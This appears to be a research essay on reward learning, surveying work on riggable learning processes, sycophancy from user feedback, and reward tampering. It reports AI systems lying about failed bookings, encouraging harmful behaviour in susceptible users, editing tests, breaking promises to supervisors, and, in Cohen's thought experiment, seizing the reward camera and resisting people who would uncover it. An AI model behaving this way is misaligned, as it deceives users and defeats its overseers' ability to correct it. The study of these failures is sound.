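An agent can choose a probe because it expects a convenient answer, as when it asks, "You don't really need all this old clutter, do you?" This differs from a self-driving car braking to find out whether the driver behind is awake.

Suppose the file assistant deletes well and sorts badly. Deleting is worth 10 to an owner who wants it, sorting is worth 4 to an owner who wants that, and the wrong plan is worth 0. The owner wants sorting with probability 0.6. Owners answer a neutral question truthfully. If the assistant asks the leading question, 90% of them say "delete", including everyone who wants deletion and five-sixths of those who want sorting.

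An assistant that takes the owner's answer as final, no matter what produced it, expects 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 from the neutral question and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 from the leading one. It therefore asks the leading question, but this doesn't change what owners want, so the true average is only 0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.4.

An assistant does better if it treats the answer as evidence and accounts for how people respond to leading questions. If the owner says "delete" to the leading question, the probability that they want deletion rises only from 0.40 to 0.44. This assistant expects 4.4 from the leading question and 6.4 from the neutral one, so it asks the neutral one.

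### A test for honest learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. Such an agent has a reason to influence what it learns, because some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others. The paper counts the learning process as open to this influence if the agent can expect its own actions to change the reward function it learns on average.

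The assistant that treats answers as evidence passes. Before it asks the leading question, it gives "delete" a probability of 0.40. Afterwards, that probability will be 0.44 nine times in ten and 0 the rest of the time, which averages 0.40. If the assistant expected a question to raise its probability on average, it should have raised it already. The assistant that takes answers as final fails, because its choice of wording can make the average either 0.40 or 0.90.

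To state this formally, let h be a complete history of what the agent does and observes. A learning process ρ gives each reward function R a probability once the history is complete. The average conclusion is a weighted mixture of reward functions:

$$e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

The process is *unriggable* if, from every point h_m that the agent might reach, the expected value of this mixture

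$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy π. Here ξ is the agent's initial belief about its environment. If some policy changes the sum, the process is *riggable*.

A stricter condition is that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ. A process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule η, which assigns reward functions to environments, such that

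$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The agent's actions can affect which environment it thinks it is in, but η doesn't depend on those actions, so they can't change which reward function is correct in that environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

### Which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever career that parent names. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function gets 10 and one who adopts the doctor's gets 1. The learning rule never changes, but its properties depend on what the parents would say:

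| What the parents would say | The learning process is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", at even odds | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each "banker" or "doctor" at even odds, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even whichever parent the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

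The middle case fails the stricter condition because of the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". In that world, a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career, while a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. No rule that depends only on the world can make both children right.

An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's reward function is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions while leaving the colours unchanged. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up with the reward function "white wins", so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because it then gets its reward by losing, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier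 than winning one.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, with a rich enough set of possible environments, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average conclusions. Two processes with the same average conclusions lead to the same best behaviour, so the chess player's counterpart would also lose on purpose. In the parent example, the counterpart needs odd reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", the child's reward function becomes one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. An uninfluenceable agent will learn facts it can't alter, but its designers still have to pick facts worth learning.

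### Giving up reward for certain

Riggable processes can make an agent do something that is worse according to every reward function it might adopt. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother now takes 1 off the reward. Asking her lowers the reward from 10 to 9 by the banker's reward function, and from 1 to 0 by the doctor's. The child still asks her, because ending up a banker with a reward of 9 is better than ending up a doctor with a reward of 1.

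An agent with an unriggable process never follows a policy that is certain to give up reward in this way. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, one can always replace the reward functions, while keeping the rule for drawing conclusions, so that the best policy is certain to give up reward. If an agent with a riggable process behaves sensibly, that therefore depends on the particular reward functions it was given.

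The researchers tested these ideas in a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The money is worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. An agent that hasn't asked either parent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer is correct, and compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent that aims for the career the mother would name, whether or not it asks her.

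| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward it expects | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each at even odds, independently | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
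| Both the same, at even odds | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say. It walks over to her anyway, because "banker" becomes its official reward function only when it hears her answer. Going straight to the money would have scored higher under either career's reward function.

In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it doesn't ask. Until it hears the answer, it values the money at half of 10. This is the more worrying failure because it's hard to notice that an agent has avoided a question. An assistant that wants to delete files and expects the owner to object could also avoid asking.

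In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, it does the wrong job and gets −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45. This figure depends on the researchers' decision that the mother is right. The agent was not told this, and a designer who cares which person an agent consults has to specify that.

### Fixing the question in advance

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use a diagram with arrows for cause and effect to explain when an agent has a reason to influence something such as a person's answer. If every path from the answer to the reward goes through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing the answer only by making it more informative. If another path leads from the answer to the reward, the agent may gain by changing what the person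 says. The assistant that takes answers as final has such a path, because its scoring of its own work depends on the answer.

The counterfactual agent in the grid has no such path. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent that has to pursue whatever somebody wrote there an hour ago can't influence it. If it has to pursue whatever will be there in an hour, it can write its own. But if its goal is what *would have been* there in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because that message is no evidence of what would have been there.

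The same construction works for any learning process ρ. The designer picks a default policy π, and the right reward function in each environment becomes the one that ρ would have reached if the agent had followed π:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

For the file assistant, the default could be to ask "sort or delete?" in those words. The assistant may still ask a leading question about clutter, but that would be a poor way to learn what to do, because its task is to do what the owner would have chosen if asked the default question.

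This approach requires the agent to have a very accurate model of the user, since nobody may ever observe the answer the owner would have given. The designer also has to define what counts as asking and who counts as the owner. A larger drawback is that people can no longer change the learning process as it runs. Suppose an assistant's goal is set by what the owner would have said if asked on Monday, and on Tuesday the owner says that tax records matter more than they had realised. The assistant can use this remark only as evidence about what the owner would have said on Monday. If the remark could replace the goal, the assistant would have a reason to influence whether the owner made it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to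 modify.

That would suit most assistants better than a perfect guarantee, because an agent that can't be steered away from Monday's answer would be very frustrating to use.

### When preferences really change

Counterfactual learning needs a fact that the agent can't alter. When a person's preferences change, there are several such facts to choose from, and the agent may have caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn to soothe her worries about her health until she enjoyed the fast food. Alice would end up truly satisfied, although the prospect might have horrified her at the start.

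Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to cover such cases. The person has a changeable state of mind θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the transition probabilities become

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

so an action can change both the world and the person. The same step can get a different score R_θ from each state of mind. An agent *influences* the person if θ develops differently from how it would have developed had the agent done nothing. This definition covers a good teacher as well as a con artist, and the mathematics doesn't tell them apart. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story about the same equations can make the influence seem desirable.

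In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first showing and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later showing +100. If each showing is scored by how Bob feels at the time, three showings total +100, so the system should convert him whenever it will interact with him for at least three steps. The same scoring method could justify an assistant that nags its owner into loving a bare desktop.

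Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it, with a reward of −10 per step. By Derek's original standard, the assistant should encourage him and keep doing so however miserable he is.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what the agent should maximise:

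| Standard | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | Converts Bob if there is time for it to pay off |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Makes Derek a poet; if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one |
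| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the agent | Makes Derek a poet; ignores any improvement the agent could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the agent must not alter how they develop | Allows only inaction in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait, which people like briefly and then regret |
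| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still make Derek a poet |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows only inaction, as with Bob |

The natural-shifts standard resembles the envelope, which holds what would have been written if nobody had turned the agent on. Derek's case therefore shows a limit of counterfactual learning. The agent has no reason to tamper with what it learns about Derek, but it still talks him into a life he can't stand.

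ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a policy only if every state of mind θ expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that can't be swapped for another passing policy that is better for one state of mind and no worse for any other. This allows the agent to influence a person if they would welcome it in every state of mind they might end up in. But a single extreme state of mind can rule out a useful action, and the more ways an agent could change someone, the more states of mind there are that could do so.

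Shortening the agent's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can't carry out slow persuasion and may not have time to benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where the person has two possible states of mind, an agent that maximises real-time reward will influence the person if the change raises long-run average reward and the agent plans far enough ahead. But a short horizon also makes the agent ignore delayed harm. A system that plans one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that plans further may avoid it because people lose trust in its recommendations.

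The examples show that each standard can fail, but they don't prove that no good standard exists. The model also leaves out people's preferences about how their minds change. Both the original Bob and the converted Bob might object to a system that set out to convert him, but in this model a reward function can't directly score a move from one state of mind to another. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds such preferences. It proposes limits on how much a system influences people, and asks whether they would endorse the changes on reflection. It presents these as normative choices that designers should state openly, and argues that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements. On that view, a file assistant would face looser requirements than a companion chatbot that talks to someone every night.

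An agent also can't tell from a changed answer alone what caused the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from changes it might ignore. It may make sense to give people's later answers more weight if they have thought the matter over, but if they are just inconsistent, the agent should use methods that tolerate noise. An owner who first says "keep" and then "delete" may have reconsidered, clicked carelessly or given in to the assistant, and each would call for a different response.

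### What language models learn from approval

Some language models have learned to win approval by trying out replies and keeping those that people liked. In other cases, developers only pushed a model harder towards replies that a fixed score already rated highly. Limits on experimenting with users could help in the first case, but they would not fix a score that rates flattery highly.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of trial and error in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down.

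In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool's output. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another, users told a therapy chatbot they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

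Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward this encouragement. The model learned to recognise and encourage these users while giving the others appropriate advice. Each conversation was a single exchange, so the model couldn't test users to find out who was susceptible. It relied on cues already in the conversation.

Common remedies worked poorly. Harmful behaviour remained even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. When another model filtered out bad conversations, the booking agent stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely detected the change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they didn't detect it at all.

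The training method explored only by random sampling, and the model's safety training often discouraged the replies that earned the most reward, but the method still found them within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues expect methods that explore better to make manipulation more effective. Their attempts to train over conversations of up to ten steps didn't produce more harm, which they put down to unstable training. The simulated users approved of some things that few real people would, but the 2% result shows that a few such people could be enough for a model to learn manipulation.

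### The GPT-4o update

Feedback from real users contributed to a public failure in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

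The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI describes a process in which the model writes responses and reward signals score them, so the model explored against those signals during training. Nothing in the account suggests that it experimented on users to find out what they would praise. OpenAI itself experimented on users when it gave the new model to a small group in an A/B test, and they liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test measured the same kind of approval that the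 model had learned to earn, so it was badly suited to finding the problem.

### Learning from live users

The company Cursor brings exploration much closer to live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor releases a version of its coding model, Composer, turns users' reactions into rewards and trains the next version, which it can release in as little as five hours. In an A/B test of this training, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

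Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward kept favoring questions over risky edits no matter how often it asked. If left unchecked, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

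The agent in the grid avoided a question because the answer would have given it a goal that earned less reward. Composer asked questions because doing so postponed a judgement. In both cases, the number of questions is a misleading measure of how much the agent was trying to learn.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating when its users are real, because they are trying to get work done and react when the model doesn't help. This is plausible when code fails to run, but less convincing when users can't see what went wrong, like the customers whose tickets didn't exist, or when they enjoy the result, like those who preferred the flattering GPT-4o.

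### Amplification without exploration

A model can become more sycophantic even if nobody runs a new experiment. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when developers optimise a language model against a fixed reward r. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and let k be how hard training pushes towards reward. In the idealised case, the new probability is

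$$\pi_k(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{k\,r(y')}}$$

Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees 30% of the time, and agreeing scores 1 point more than correcting. Training with k at 1 would raise agreement to 54%, and with k at 2, to 76%. If agreeing instead scored 1 point less than correcting, training with k at 1 would reduce agreement to 14%. This training only changes how often the model gives responses it could already give, so it wouldn't teach a model that never agreed with false beliefs to start agreeing with them.

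For any behaviour g, Shapira and colleagues prove that the change for small k is approximately

$$k\,\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,r)$$

so sycophancy grows if, among the original model's responses, the agreeable ones tend to score higher. They measured this by having public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreeing scored higher on average.

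They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Picking from more responses led to more agreement on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and to more correction on the others. No one reacted to the model's responses during this test.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its original level, so in the example above it would be 1. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, because a response can endorse a view by what it leaves out, and a model under training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

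Human choices may favour agreement less than this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses from three collections of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These gaps were often largest where agreeing was appropriate, for example because the user was right. For false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in one collection and −2.3 in another.

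These results are consistent with the theorem, because a preference for flattery that is weak on average can still be strong on some questions, and hard optimisation will amplify it there. But they are evidence against the claim that people reward flattery everywhere, and they suggest that it matters who gives the feedback and what the developers ask them to judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other sources of inappropriate agreement. They trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, but randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

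The largest effect in the study came without any training. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 finished models. An agent that has probed well will have much of the information in such a profile, and could use it to serve the user or to tell them what they want to hear.

Manipulation can also come from instructions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), 14 of 15 models pushed a goal set by the business deploying them, and 12 targeted customers who had disclosed distress or financial strain. Those models didn't need trial and error to learn that such customers were easier to sway. Two GPT models showed no significant targeting, so the behaviour isn't inevitable.

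Ordinary conversations can show what users approve of, but not what training on that approval would do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If they had given the draft a thumbs-up when they first read it, a system trained on those ratings would learn to write more messages like it.

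## Learning what gets rewarded instead of what is wanted

Suppose the owner of the crowded desktop clicks a thumbs-up whenever they like what the assistant has done. After fifty clicks, the assistant could conclude either that the owner wants a tidy desktop and clicks to report having one, or that the click itself is what counts. Both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well as long as the owner clicks only when the desktop is tidy, but they lead to different behaviour once the assistant notices that it controls the mouse and could click the thumbs-up itself.

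An agent with a riggable learning process may try to change what the owner says, but this assistant could get its reward without involving the owner.

### The number on the box

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) imagine a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, from 0 to 1. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box removes the usual worry that people might measure the wrong thing, but Cohen and his coauthors argue that a capable enough agent would want to find out which hypothesis about its reward is true, and would then take control of the signal. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen adds that nobody can give the agent a ready-made model of the real world,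 so it has to learn for itself how its actions affect the number.

The interviewer asks why the designers can't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answers that there is no clear way to write a program that chooses actions according to what that sentence means. Language models now follow many such instructions, but they learn to do so partly from reward signals, so the ambiguity between what is wanted and what gets rewarded remains.

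The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains that the agent can test which number determines its reward by putting a piece of paper between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper has 1 written on it, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent gets 1, because its reward is always the number the camera sees. It then sets out to maximise the number in front of the camera.

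The value of information explains why an agent would bother with this test. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a probability q of only 0.01, and the box is likely to stay at 0.6. If the camera hypothesis is true, leaving the paper in place earns an extra 0.4 at every step. The test takes 0.1 off the reward, because the agent could have spent the time improving the world. If N steps remain and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the test is worth running when

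$$q\times 0.4\times N>0.1$$

With 1,000 steps left, the left side is 4, so the agent runs the test. With 10 steps left, it is 0.04, so the agent leaves the camera alone. If q were one in a million, the agent would need more than 250,000 steps. An agent that starts with a stronger belief in the box therefore has to plan further ahead for the test to be worthwhile, but it may still run the test.

No experiment can rule out the camera hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera and so fits the hypothesis. If people take the paper away and hold up a 0 as a reprimand, the agent's reward is still the number the camera recorded. Replacing the camera with a cable doesn't help, because the reward would then always match the signal in the cable.

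An agent might instead treat rewards as messages that can be wrong. It would know that it had written the 1 itself, so it would learn nothing about the box from it. Cohen and colleagues argue that such an agent still has to learn what the messages are about, and one possible answer is that people are satisfied when a large reward is sent. No observation refutes this answer either. But the paper with the 1 on it no longer refutes the box hypothesis, so the agent's initial beliefs matter much more.

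The danger of a covered camera is that people would want to uncover it. An agent that wants to be as sure as possible of seeing a 1 at every future step has reason to stop them, and to keep gathering resources that make its control of the camera slightly more secure.

### What the argument assumes

Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions, which fail in different ways:

| What they assume about an advanced agent | What could happen otherwise |
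|---|---|
| It thinks of hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do | It never thinks of the camera hypothesis |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them | It notices the ambiguity but doesn't test it |
| It has no large initial bias towards the box hypothesis | The camera hypothesis is too improbable to be worth testing |
| The test costs little under either hypothesis | The agent would lose too much if the box hypothesis were true |
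| With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | It has no way to take control of the signal |
| It can probably beat weaker opponents at any game it is possible to win | People stop it |

A Bayes-optimal agent, by definition, accounts for the costs and benefits of learning. Planning exploration well helped the file assistant ask better questions, but here it makes the agent more likely to cover the camera.

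A general preference for simple explanations gives the box hypothesis little advantage, because both hypotheses require almost the same model of the world. The agent has to model the box, the camera and the paper anyway to predict what it will see, and the hypotheses differ only in which number they treat as the reward. A designer could add a bias towards the box by hand, but would have to specify "the number on the box" in terms of whatever the agent has learned, and a real task has no such box.

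Tampering may also be impossible or not worthwhile for the agent. For example, an agent that can only output chess moves cannot hold up a piece of paper. Cohen and colleagues reply that an agent with an internet connection could set up helpers that nobody notices. One helper could arrange for someone to replace a keyboard with a faulty one that swaps certain keys, which would let the agent test its hypotheses undetected. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most agents lacked the ability to tamper seriously. That is less reassuring now that developers have given language models control of computers that may also hold the programs that grade them.

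### Does training make agents want reward?

The most basic objection is that training may not produce an agent that wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so the resulting model may have no concept of reward, let alone a desire for it. An assistant rewarded for tidy desktops might learn good tidying habits or come to like tidy desktops. If it never clicked its own thumbs-up button during training, reward never strengthened that behaviour. If it can foresee that clicking would change what it wants, it may avoid the button for the same reason people avoid addictive drugs.

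Cohen's argument starts from a different kind of agent. In the interview, he describes reinforcement learning as a program that learns how its actions lead to rewards and picks actions to maximise them. Such an agent aims at reward because its designers built it to, regardless of what training would do to a neural network. Turner's objection therefore doesn't refute the magic-box argument for planners of this kind, but it removes the grounds for assuming that every system trained with reward is such a planner.

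Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models between these two, which pursue something closely tied to being selected by training. One might pursue reward for the current episode, and another might pursue the credit that the training algorithm assigns to a single action. Redwood Research sees no special reason to expect the classic reward-seeker rather than another member of this group.

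### Removing the reason to test

Cohen and colleagues review several ways to build an agent that would not tamper. Each changes a different part of the calculation about the paper.

*Myopia* makes N small. The agent with 10 steps left had no reason to run the test, because it had too little time to benefit from the result. Myopia prevents tampering only if tampering takes longer than the agent's horizon. An assistant that can click its own thumbs-up in one step gains immediately, so designers also have to keep the signal out of its reach within that horizon. A short horizon also makes the agent less useful for long projects.

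An agent that learns by imitation copies what people do rather than maximising a reward signal, so it gains nothing from learning what the signal means. But it will struggle to do much better than the people it copies, and doing better is often the reason for using reinforcement learning.

Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization*, which lets an agent improve somewhat on human behaviour. The agent considers the actions a person might take, ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it would be for a person. If a person would cover the camera once in a million decisions, the agent will do it at most once in 10,000. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day could still cover the camera within days.

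A *risk-averse* agent judges each plan by the worst result among the hypotheses it finds plausible. If the box hypothesis is one of them, the worst result of the test is a loss of 0.1 with nothing in return, so the agent doesn't run it, however many steps remain. But nearly every plan looks bad under some hypothesis, so a very pessimistic agent may do almost nothing. Such an agent is also hard to build. Cohen said in the interview that he was stuck trying to get a pessimistic learner to run efficiently while still modelling its situation well.

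With *inverse reinforcement learning*, people don't send a reward, so the agent has no reward signal to seize. But it still sees their behaviour through cameras, keyboards and files, so it may confuse what people do with what its records show them doing. Forging a record of a contented user would then work as well for the agent as putting the paper in front of the camera. Cohen and colleagues argue that approximate solutions to assistance games can fail similarly.

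### Designing an agent with nothing to gain from tampering

Everitt and colleagues look for objectives under which an agent gains nothing by tampering, however capable it becomes. They distinguish the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task people have in mind, from the *observed reward*, which the agent actually receives. An agent can make the two differ by changing the information that goes into the reward function, the program that computes the reward, for example by covering the camera. It can also change the reward function itself, either by rewriting the program that reads the number or by corrupting the feedback that trains such a program.

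In their running example, an agent pushes objects around a small grid containing one diamond and three rocks. It scores 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock there, so its best possible score is 1. Suppose there is also a switch that makes each rock add a point instead. An agent that maximises observed reward will flip the switch and push everything into the goal area, for a score of 4.

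*Current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function) makes the agent score all its plans with its current reward function. A future with one diamond and three rocks in the goal area is worth 1 − 3 = −2 under that function, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

This creates another problem if the designers later decide they do want rocks. The agent would have a reason to keep the designers away from the switch, because today's function gives a low score to a future full of rocks. In one version of the method, the agent plans as if it will always pursue today's function, even if someone flips the switch. It then has no reason to flip the switch or guard it, although it may start jobs that it later abandons. Another approach uses an uninfluenceable learning process, in which the position of the switch is only evidence about what the designers want.

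Designers can protect the information by applying the reward function to what the agent believes about the world instead of to the raw image. An agent that has covered the camera still believes that the box shows 0.6, so its reward stays at 0.6. The reward function must be able to find the box, or the diamonds, inside the agent's model of the world. This is easy in a grid but can be very hard in a large neural network.

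Everitt and colleagues show that combining such principles can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering. They analyse the objective that designers give the agent, and set aside the possibility that training produces a system with a different objective. Turner's objection applies here too, because if a network has merely learned some habits, changing the objective that designers specify may not change what the network does.

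### Whose preferences does a language model follow?

When a grader rewards help, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to help, so the two are hard to tell apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about their grader. They count a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Like Turner, they note that a model can earn high reward without thinking about reward.

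They had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each set and then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The measure was

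$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where f is a feature such as list comprehensions, G is the grader and D is whoever disagrees with it. Each term is how often a copy's code has the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Earlier trials without the conflict had failed. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law requiring list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it started using list comprehensions. If documents mention only the grader's preference, a helpful model may likewise conclude that users share it.

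Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of the model at each stage, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

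They then tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to succeed. In each set of documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
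|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before it saw any documents, so being told that the grader wanted results didn't make it much more dishonest. It became far more honest when told that the grader wanted honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. The early and late models differed in a similar way in another test, which involved falsifying reports to regulators.

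Training a model to cheat also had a large effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to edit the tests they were supposed to pass. The average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

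Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. It usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The documents may also have made one party more persuasive by accident, but that can't explain why the gap grew during training, because the researchers used the same documents at every stage. A more serious limit is that they measured this growth in a single training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks.

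*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs in a usable way. Still, the failure is a good reason not to assume the o3 result holds for reinforcement learning in general.

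### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking does grow during some training runs, researchers need to explain why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

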